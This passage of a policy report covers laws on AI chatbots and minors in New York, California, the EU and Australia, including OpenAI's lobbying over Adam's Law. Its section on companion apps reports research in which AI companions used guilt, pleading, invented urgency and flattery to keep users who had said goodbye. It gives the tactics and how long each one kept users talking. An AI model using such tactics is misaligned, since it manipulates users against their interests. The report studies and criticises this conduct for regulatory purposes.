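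The start date may also change. The law as passed takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1. Bot Mutiny adds that the Senate's website lists the law as chapter 368, with an approval memo from the governor. New York governors often use these memos to record amendments that legislators have promised to make.

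### What businesses object to

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues against an earlier draft of the bill. The council, which lobbies for New York employers, wanted the state to give its 2025 law time to work, because the law had been in force for less than six months and the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it. Legislators met some of the council's other objections by removing the ban on chatbots using "I" and the provision allowing private lawsuits.

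Several objections still apply. The law does not specifically exempt education, and the council noted that an AI tutor's comment such as "I think you did a great job on that answer" could count as an opinion. Companies get no chance to correct a first violation before facing penalties, and the attorney general can add new features to the list. Adults will also have to prove their age to use ordinary functions such as long-term memory, which will reduce their privacy.

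The council's complaint about vagueness is the most serious. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law doesn't define flattery, and a court that found terms such as "best interests" too vague in California's design code might find this term too vague as well. The attorney general could reduce this risk by issuing a measurable definition, such as one based on comparing how often a chatbot and a panel of people endorse the same questionable conduct, as the Stanford researchers did.

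With such a definition, the ban would address the harm with the best experimental evidence, one that most of the earlier state laws do not address. It would still protect only minors, even though the Stanford participants were adults.

### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws. The order couldn't repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would displace them. The draft had to exempt "child safety protections", and JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for this reason. The exemption may partly explain why lawmakers have done less for adults, even though JCOTS found documented harm in both groups. It limits what the advisers could propose to Congress, so it doesn't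 clearly protect a state's child-safety law from a lawsuit.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS reviewed the main bills:

- **The KIDS Act** had passed the House but not the Senate. It would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours.
- **The SAFE BOTs Act**, which had not advanced beyond introduction, contains similar duties toward minors, but it would also block states from passing laws on the same matters.
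- **The GUARD Act**, also at the introduction stage, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for everyone else who uses them.

Of these three bills, JCOTS identifies only the SAFE BOTs Act as displacing state law. The Senate has not yet agreed to the KIDS Act, so the bill's final wording could still affect the states.

The SAFE BOTs Act would require disclosures, crisis referrals and three-hour reminders, much like SB 243. If Congress passed it with the block on state laws, companies could argue that New York's ban on flattering minors is void because it covers the same matters as the Act. California and New York added stronger laws about a year after their first ones, but under the SAFE BOTs Act, states might have to persuade Congress to make such changes.

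## California's Adam's Law and OpenAI's part in it

California's second companion-chatbot law grew out of AB 1064, a bill on children's use of these chatbots that Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and the Assembly had passed it 59 to 12, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025).

In his veto message, Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work with legislators on a new bill the following year (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on lobbying by technology companies (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan's office singled out OpenAI in a press release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*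 (2025), accusing the company of opposing protections for children just before it promised adults a less restricted product.

### From the ballot to the legislature

In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. Common Sense Media and OpenAI prepared rival measures, then merged them in January 2026 into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), so they did not have to campaign against each other.

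Legislators could have amended the merged measure only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. A weak rule in it would therefore have been harder to replace than one in an ordinary law, which a simple majority can usually change.

In March, child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups jointly published an open letter against the measure, titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, later told legislators that the measure had contained "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. OpenAI also funded a coalition to build support for its approach but did not make this clear to groups the coalition contacted, so endorsements gathered this way are poor evidence of independent support.

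Business groups preferred the legislature for their own reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that everyone affected could take part in the process there. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted their campaign, and legislators built on its framework in two parallel bills, including Senator Padilla's SB 1119.

OpenAI then lobbied over the wording. Forlini (2026) explains in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that this was a clear change of strategy, because OpenAI had argued against separate state laws on AI in 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the discussions.

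Legislators amended SB 1119 on June 25, August 17 and August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 on August 31. Newsom signed it on September 10 along with other measures, which LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) covers. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents supported it.

### What companies must do from July 2027

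Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that definition to cover some general-purpose assistants.

A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections designed for children. Suppose a 15-year-old downloads a chatbot app. Under a separate California law, her phone's operating system collects her age when someone sets up the account, and the app must request her age bracket, 13 to 15. Once the company receives the bracket, the law treats the company as knowing her age. This closes much of the gap that COPPA left, though the bracket may be wrong if someone entered the wrong age on the phone.

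If she uses a web browser instead, there may be no signal. The company must then reasonably determine whether she is a minor, under standards that the state attorney general is still finalizing. Eichen and Leong report that the draft rules accept facial age estimation and government identification but reject self-declaration.

Most of the remaining duties begin on July 1, 2027, and apply to companies that allow minors. By default, the 15-year-old's chatbot can't carry information from earlier conversations into new ones, send her push notifications, or let her chat for more than an hour at a stretch or two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that such limits might suit a companion product but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. Teenagers whose parents never link an account will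 have no lawful way around the limits, which gives them a reason to pose as adults.

The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward minors. A chatbot may not:

- encourage self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol use
- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express or simulate romantic interest
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
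- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- use excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to return often

The other seven include sexual material, unapproved medical treatment and requests for gifts. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, a single bad reply doesn't necessarily break the law. The law still allows simulated friendship, which a California teachers' union had asked legislators to ban along with simulated affection.

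Before releasing a new chatbot or substantially changing an existing one, a company must assess the risks to children and take steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider severe psychological harm, but only if it is reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child". The California Chamber of Commerce called this standard nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much. The wording could also work against the children most at risk, since a company might argue that an ordinary child would not have been hurt.

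Companies that ban minors, such as Anthropic, avoid most of these duties. Anthropic must still either determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children, and it must publish a description of how it complies. Even these requirements are a change for companies that have relied on a minimum age in their terms of service. Forlini overstates the exemption in reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

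The exemption also lets a small company comply cheaply by excluding minors altogether. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid a ban on minors' use, but his second law may still lead some companies to impose one.

### Six months with fewer duties toward minors

SB 243 required companies to give users they knew to be minors AI disclosures and reminders every three hours, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and requests. Adam's Law deletes these duties when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties that replace them start six months later.

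The law's age-assurance section has no delayed start, so it seems to apply from January. For half a year, California companies will therefore have to find out which users are minors while owing them fewer specific protections than they do now. A company can choose to apply the protections for minors to everyone instead of checking ages, but those protections don't take effect until July either.

The deletion probably responds to TechNet's complaint that the two laws would set different rules for the same reminders. Another of Padilla's bills would have amended the same part of SB 243, but it stalled at the end of August (GovBuddy's *SB 300*).

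The practical harm may be small. SB 243's crisis protocol still applies to users of every age, and a company that removed its sexual content filters for six months would risk lawsuits under other laws. The three-hour reminder was also weak. But a minor harmed during those months can't rely on the deleted duties to seek SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000.

### How the rules changed from draft to law

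Comparing the merged ballot measure, the June 25 version of SB 1119 and the final law shows which protections legislators added and which they weakened.

| Rule | Merged measure, January | SB 1119, June 25 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms to assess | Serious physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination | Same as June |
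| Alerts to a linked parent | "In a timely manner" if there is a material risk of severe harm | Within 12 hours if there is a substantial risk of any listed harm | One of two permitted responses to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
| Time limits | Parents can set them | One hour per conversation and two hours a day by default | One hour per continuous session and two hours a day by default |
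| Memory | Parents can control it | Off by default, with chats deleted within 48 hours | Off by default, with exceptions |
| Romance | Unlawful if sexually explicit or harmful to real relationships | No separate ban | Unlawful |
| Flattery | No specific rule | Unlawful if "excessively sycophantic" | Unlawful if excessive and disproportionate |
| Independent audits | Yearly | Yearly | Every two years, with the first by 2029 for existing chatbots |
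| Full audit report | Filed with the attorney general | Filed with the attorney general | Available to the attorney general on request, for cause |
| Suits by injured children under the new rules | None | Yes, with punitive damages | Yes, for some duties |
| Largest state penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional | Same as June |

On most points, the June text was much stronger than the ballot measure. The measure barred outputs that promote isolation or exclusive emotional reliance, but it listed them as examples of statements that would make a child believe she was talking to a human. Read literally, it might not have covered a chatbot that disclosed that it was software but still encouraged her to drop her friends. The final law bans chatbots from encouraging such emotional reliance whether or not the child believes they are human.

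One advantage of the measure over SB 243 was that it covered almost any conversational AI open to the public. Under SB 243, the maker of a general assistant can still argue that its product doesn't meet the definition of a companion.

Legislators reworded the flattery rule after June, and the new wording may miss much of the problem. The June text covered a chatbot that, to keep a user engaged, validated her preferences or desires so much that it was likely to impair her judgment. The final law covers excessive praise or flattery, which is easier to apply because nobody has to prove the chatbot's effect on the user's judgment. But the Stanford experiments suggest that endorsement does harm even without a warm tone, so a chatbot that calmly sides with a teenager in every quarrel might hurt her without praising her.

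The time limit changed in a similar way. The June text limited a single conversation to an hour, while the final law limits a continuous session. Safeguards weaken as the text of a conversation builds up, not simply with time. Under the final law, a 16-year-old can stop after an hour and resume the same conversation the next day, with all its earlier messages.

The law treats memory more carefully than New York's does. A company can use information from earlier chats when necessary for the child's safety, so a chatbot could consider a suicide attempt that a teenager mentioned last week. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law also seems to let a company turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening.

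### When a company must tell parents

If a company determines that there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, Adam's Law requires it to do at least one of two things. It can notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can give the child a direct way to contact the 988 crisis line or a similar service. *A Victory for Children*, a press release Senator Steve Padilla's office issued when the bill passed, lists notifying a parent as a requirement, but a company can comply with the law by giving the child the crisis contact instead.

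A company can therefore comply by showing the teenager a button that connects her to a counselor, and her parents may learn nothing. The company has a firmer duty to tell them only once it knows that she has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot. It must then notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which could help the family find out what happened.

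There are good reasons not to require an alert to parents every time. Some teenagers have abusive parents, and others might stop confiding in anyone if they expected their parents to be told. A counselor may also respond more skillfully than a frightened parent. But the button helps only teenagers who press it. A law could require both the button and parental alerts, with an exception for dangerous homes, as the merged measure did for alerts that weren't in a child's best interest.

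The slow and missing parental alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests could have put OpenAI, the largest company, in breach of the 12-hour June deadline, at least where the accounts were properly linked. Under the final law, OpenAI could rely on crisis-line access instead.

### Audits that may not test the chatbot

The merged measure directed the attorney general to write rules requiring auditors to test a chatbot's actual outputs through controlled accounts. The final law requires a report on whether the company has adopted and followed suitable policies, along with documentation of the testing of its safeguards. An auditor may test the chatbot independently, but the law doesn't clearly require it.

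Auditors under Adam's Law could approve a company's procedures for preventing dependence without finding out whether its chatbot makes teenagers dependent. The chemical industry's certification had a similar weakness, though auditors under Adam's Law will have more specific requirements to check, such as the two-hour limit.

Companies will also choose and pay their auditors. They cannot tie payment to the result or hire an auditor in which they have a financial interest, but a lenient auditor could still attract more clients, as COPPA's certifiers can. The auditor must certify the full report under penalty of perjury, but the attorney general routinely receives only a summary. The company writes that summary, and a company officer vouches for it, but not under penalty of perjury.

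The attorney general needs cause to obtain the full audit report, but the best evidence of a problem may be in that report. Complaints from the public could provide cause, and the attorney general must set up a way to receive them by January 2028. The company must also publish a high-level summary of each audit. Some details of the auditors' independence depend on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027, but the timetable and disclosure limits do not.

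### Which injured children can sue

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for her, can sue a company over failures in crisis response, safety features, default settings or notices, or for doing too little to prevent the banned behaviors. She can't sue under this law just because a company skipped an audit or misjudged her age. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

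These limits reduce trivial claims but also make it hard to sue over emotional dependence. A teenager who gradually withdraws from her friends may be worse off without reaching the required level of distress. Legislators also removed the June text's express provision for punitive damages, which courts impose to punish especially bad conduct.

Families still have more power than they would have had under the ballot measure, which left enforcement of its new duties to the attorney general. The measure preserved families' rights under other state laws, but they would have had to bring those claims individually, not as a class.

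### What start-ups and free-speech critics object to

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, opposed the June text because yearly risk assessments and audits would cost small companies proportionately more than large ones. It also objected that the ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague and might violate the First Amendment.

Legislators addressed much of the objection about cost. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, and one risk assessment can cover several similar chatbots. But a company must assess each new chatbot or substantial change before release, so a start-up that updates its product often could need more than one assessment a year.

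The audit exemption uses revenue as a stand-in for risk, but a company with modest revenue could have millions of teenage users and go years without an audit. A threshold based on the number of minors using a chatbot would spare harmless start-ups without exempting popular companion services.

Several of the bans concern what a chatbot says, and no authoritative ruling has settled the objection that they restrict protected speech. The committee's staff replied that a language model composes its own output and doesn't simply carry a message that a person has chosen. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media, that constitutional protection may weaken as software acts with less human direction. They also quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped". If a court struck down the flattery ban, the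 rest of the law could survive because its provisions are severable.

### Did OpenAI raise the standard or shape it to fit?

The more favorable reading is that OpenAI, the dominant company, accepted rules well beyond the measure it had first agreed with Common Sense Media. It ended up supporting default time limits, a rule on flattery, higher penalties and allowing injured children to sue. Some of these rules go beyond what its product already does. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) lists quiet hours, study hours and break reminders among ChatGPT's features for teenagers, but no default daily limit. It also calls memory "integral" to the teenage version, while the law requires memory to be off by default for those under 16.

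OpenAI's support may also have helped the bill become law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and it was probably easier for him to sign one that the largest chatbot company had endorsed. However, Common Sense Media, the bill's authors and the families had been pressing for rules before OpenAI changed its position, so the company was not the main source of pressure.

The less favorable reading is that OpenAI backed rules close to what it had already built. It launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, ten days before it wrote to Newsom, and in the letter it presented the product as an example of the bill's protections in practice. Its rules for teenagers already prohibited romance, claims of sentience and encouragement of emotional dependence. Banning these behaviors would require little change from OpenAI but could force a companion company to redesign its main product. Even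 the daily limit would affect few teenagers if OpenAI's figures for their average use are right.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to reach Newsom in the week before the bill passed. A person familiar with the matter denied that they had spoken directly. On August 28, legislators amended the bill, partly to narrow when families could sue. These late changes add to suspicion about OpenAI's influence, but nobody has shown that Altman's effort affected them.

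Similar wording doesn't prove influence either. The June text predates ChatGPT for Teens, so OpenAI may have designed parts of the product to comply with the bill. Other companies took part in the negotiations, and some changes that suited the industry had other supporters. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked for audits every two years instead of every year. The audit exemption also doesn't fit the theory that OpenAI wanted to raise its rivals' costs, because it spares smaller companies until 2032 while OpenAI has to pay for audits.

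Both readings are probably partly right. Moving from the ballot to the legislature produced stronger rules for chatbots' behavior and gave families a way to enforce them. After June, several changes made it easier for companies to comply and harder for outsiders to check whether they had. In its letter, OpenAI also anticipates "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the law takes effect. If the company seeks looser limits on memory or supports fuller disclosure of audits, that will be better evidence of its aims than its endorsement was.

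## The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025, almost two years before Adam's Law takes effect in California. Article 5 of the AI Act protects adults as well as children, and it covers any AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But it is much harder to use against a chatbot, because it bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Adam's Law instead lists behaviors that companies must try to prevent.

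### What a regulator has to prove

The two Article 5 bans that matter most for chatbots are Article 5(1)(a), on manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerable people. To show a violation of either ban, a regulator has to prove every element of it.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Putting an AI system on the market, into service or to use | Same |
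| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behavior | The aim or effect is to materially distort behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The aim or effect is to materially distort behavior |
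| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Same |

The regulator must also show a plausible causal link from the method to the changed behavior, and from that behavior to the harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

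According to the guidelines, a company can break Article 5(1)(a) without intending to manipulate anyone. A model may pick up manipulative behavior from its training data, or learn it because human raters reward it. Sycophancy often develops from such ratings, so the ban could in principle cover flattery that nobody designed. However, the Commission would not apply the ban to incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

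Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behavior. The Commission uses it to illustrate the psychological harm that the ban covers. The second also uses a human-like design to keep people engaged, but it falls outside the ban because it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps could look identical, so a company would have to study how its app affected users to find out which kind it had built.

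The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure. To decide whether a harm is significant, a regulator should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

Article 5(1)(b) should be easier to use on behalf of children. The regulator doesn't have to show that the chatbot impaired a child's ability to make an informed decision, because that ability is already limited in children. The European Commission considers under-18s especially prone to becoming attached to AI, and recommends a precautionary approach when the risk to them is uncertain. But if a technique works on users regardless of age, the Commission would generally apply Article 5(1)(a) instead, while taking account of the greater harm to children.

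Loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. A regulator would have to use Article 5(1)(a) against an app that exploited adults' loneliness.

The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a companion chatbot start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks regulators should interpret the bans narrowly.

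### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best-documented candidate for an Article 5 case is how some companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, repeating this 200 times per app. Two researchers checked the companions' replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint that the user would miss something.

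Five of the apps gave manipulative responses in 37.4% of their replies. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. Because the conversations were so short, the results show how the apps treat new users, but not people who have used them for months.

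De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people talking. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six replies, five of them based on the manipulative replies from the apps. Participants could then leave by clicking a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

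| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
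| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking, but they didn't make people want to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept talking, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

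A 15-minute chat with a new companion may be too short to produce much guilt. Knox and colleagues report that some Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, but neither is comparable to a months-long relationship.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the exchanges. They found the hint more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit the app, criticize it to others or hold its maker liable. The tactic that kept people longest therefore seems unlikely to produce many complaints, so regulators will have to look for it themselves.

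*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined the wider design of five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, the researchers used each app as a new customer would, bought a subscription and recorded every dark pattern they noticed. They counted 276. This total includes minor annoyances, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", and the researchers sometimes disagreed about what to count.

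When they told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and said it "would miss you deeply". This test used only one message per app, but the results fit the earlier findings.

The apps also use the relationship to sell things. Replika shows the user's companion behind its subscription screen, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, which users can raise to unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Several apps make it hard to find out what a subscription includes or how to cancel it.

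### Would Article 5 cover a manipulative goodbye?

If a regulator investigated an app whose companions plead with users not to leave, the technique would be the easiest element of the ban to prove. Investigators could repeat the goodbye test in a few days, and they wouldn't need evidence of what the company intended.

The company might reply that the user deliberately chose a possessive character. That defense would be reasonable in some cases, since the Commission treats informed consent as a sign of lawful persuasion, but it would be weak if the app's standard companion behaved the same way. The company would also struggle to argue that such replies were unavoidable, because Flourish produced none in response to 200 goodbyes.

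Material distortion would be harder to prove. The experiments show that manipulative replies change what people do, but the law requires a substantial effect. Most people who kept talking still knew they wanted to leave, and the average delay was under two minutes. The company's records could provide better evidence. If it tested different goodbyes on users and kept the ones that lengthened conversations, those records would show both its aim and the effect.

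Significant harm would be the hardest element to prove. Neither De Freitas and colleagues nor Rauh and colleagues measured users' mental health. A delay of a minute or two does no serious damage by itself, so the regulator would have to show that repeated pleas to stay were likely to lead to something worse, such as dependence, lost sleep or isolation. It would also have to separate the effect of these pleas from the effects of the rest of the app and the user's other troubles.

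Because the ban covers practices that are "reasonably likely" to cause harm, the regulator doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt. A company could also produce better evidence by removing manipulative goodbyes for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' sleep, loneliness and spending over several months. Spending might be the best basis for a first case, because it is much easier to measure than dependence and the ban also covers financial harm.

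The Commission encourages companies to follow industry standards to prevent harm. Following them could help a company defend itself even if the standards are weak. Five of the six apps in the goodbye test produced manipulative replies, so common practice among companion apps is a poor guide to what is safe.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The law firm Cobalt confirms that this duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The duty is much easier to enforce than Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation, because a regulator only has to check whether the chatbot tells people it is AI.

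Telling users that they are talking to an AI probably does little to prevent manipulation. Participants in the main goodbye experiment knew they were talking to an AI companion, and the manipulative replies still delayed their leaving. The Commission says a notice reduces the risk of deception, but a chatbot with one could still break Article 5. Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single warning is enough for an app designed for long, intimate conversations. Repeated warnings, like those New York and California require, might not help much either.

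### Why most companion apps are not "high-risk"

The Act's most detailed safety rules apply to high-risk systems, whose makers must assess and reduce risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and access to essential services, but not companionship. AI in certain regulated products can also count as high-risk, so a chatbot could qualify if it were part of a medical device or toy that requires outside safety approval, though most companion apps are not part of either.

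Emotion recognition systems are on the high-risk list, but the Act defines them as systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. An app that detects sadness in a user's voice might therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it in her messages would not be. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) criticizes rules that depend on the source of the data, because two systems can draw the same conclusion about a person yet fall into different legal categories. The criticism applies well to companion apps, whose users often describe their feelings in writing.

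Rauh and colleagues want the EU to classify AI services as high-risk if they can form relationships with users, and suggest updating the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add uses to the list by itself, but only within the areas the list already covers, so legislators would probably have to add companionship as a new area.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Legislators had a chance to do this when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to regulated products from August 2, 2028. The delay makes little difference to most companion apps, which the rules would not have covered. The amendments also gave companies with existing products four more months to start marking AI-generated content,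 but did not delay the duty to tell users that they are talking to AI.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation remain in force. Legislators added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent and one on those that create child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives December 2, 2026 as the start date for the new bans.

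The new bans could be a useful model for chatbots. A company can break them even if it didn't design its system to produce the banned images, if those images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The regulator doesn't have to prove that a particular image caused significant harm. A similar rule could ban manipulative goodbyes if testers can reproduce them and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop them. This would work less well for flattery, which is harder to define.

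The amendments also clarified who supervises chatbots. The Commission's AI Office is generally responsible when the chatbot's developer, or another company in the same group, also makes the general-purpose model behind it, as with ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities generally supervise companion apps that rely on an unrelated company's model.

The European Parliament and Council also allow the AI Office, during an investigation, to make a company's commitments legally binding. A promise such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors could then become enforceable.

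### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Companies have had more influence over the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and many other products. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code describes how they can do this. Independent experts led the drafting and published the code in July 2025. About 1,000 participants contributed, including academics and civil society groups, and model makers had their own workshops with the drafters. The code is not co-regulation in the usual sense, because industry did not write it and companies can choose whether to sign.

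Signatories must assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the code mainly addresses manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companion chatbots that make lonely users feel guilty fit this description much less well than models that could sway an election.

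By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission can then focus on whether the company follows the code, while a company that hasn't signed must show compliance in some other way. As the 2026 regulation makes clear, signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. It also does not exempt the company from Article 5.

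The code therefore does little for users of companion apps. Most companies behind these apps don't make models powerful enough to fall under its safety chapter, and the signatories that do make such models can comply without testing how a companion app built on them responds when a user says goodbye.

The Commission could originally have given the code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. The 2026 amendments removed this power. A weak code is now less likely to become law, but the Commission has also lost a way to extend a good code to companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta.

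### Enforcement and the planned Digital Fairness Act

In 2026, Rauh and colleagues described the AI Act as "yet to be enforced". Member states were supposed to choose their supervisory authorities by August 2, 2025, but there have been delays in setting them up, according to the 2026 regulation. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to these authorities, which can also investigate on their own initiative.

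Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika without relying on the AI Act. In February 2023, it ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not established a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks, even though the company claimed to exclude minors. Rauh and colleagues found similar privacy problems in the other four apps they examined.

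The Italian authority could fine Luka without proving that Replika had harmed anyone's mental health, so the case was much simpler than one under Article 5. But because the case was about data protection, the fine did not require Luka to stop Replika from using guilt when users say goodbye.

Consumer law might work better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the Commission counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. An authority doesn't have to show that the practice caused significant harm, so the experiments on goodbyes would be more useful in a consumer case than in one under Article 5.

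The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text, so new duties are probably years away.

Rauh and colleagues want the new Act to extend the EU's list of unfair practices to generative AI. Practices already on the list are unlawful even without proof of their effect on consumers. If the list included emotional pressure on users who are trying to leave, a regulator could prove a violation with a few days of test conversations.

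## Australia's industry-drafted, legally binding codes

Australia's industry codes are legally binding, unlike the EU's code of practice, which model makers can decline to sign. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations draft a code for their part of the online industry. Once the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, accepts the code, it binds every company in that part of the industry.

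The Act divides the industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines and app stores. When the Commissioner asks for a code, the associations write a draft, give the public at least 30 days to comment and then submit it. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) explains that the Commissioner can register a code only if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". Otherwise, the Commissioner can write a binding standard.

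If a company breaks a registered code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply. A company that disobeys the direction faces civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. Breaking a standard can lead to a penalty without a direction first. eSafety points out that standards also get more democratic scrutiny, since Parliament can disallow a standard but not a code.

Companies therefore have good reason to offer just enough to get their code registered. The minimum they must offer depends on which drafts the Commissioner will refuse and how soon the Commissioner could replace a rejected draft with a standard.

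### The first round of codes

The first round of codes covered the worst material, mainly child sexual abuse and terrorist content. In 2023, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant accepted most of the associations' drafts.

| Section of the industry | Decision on the draft | Rules took effect |
|---|---|---|
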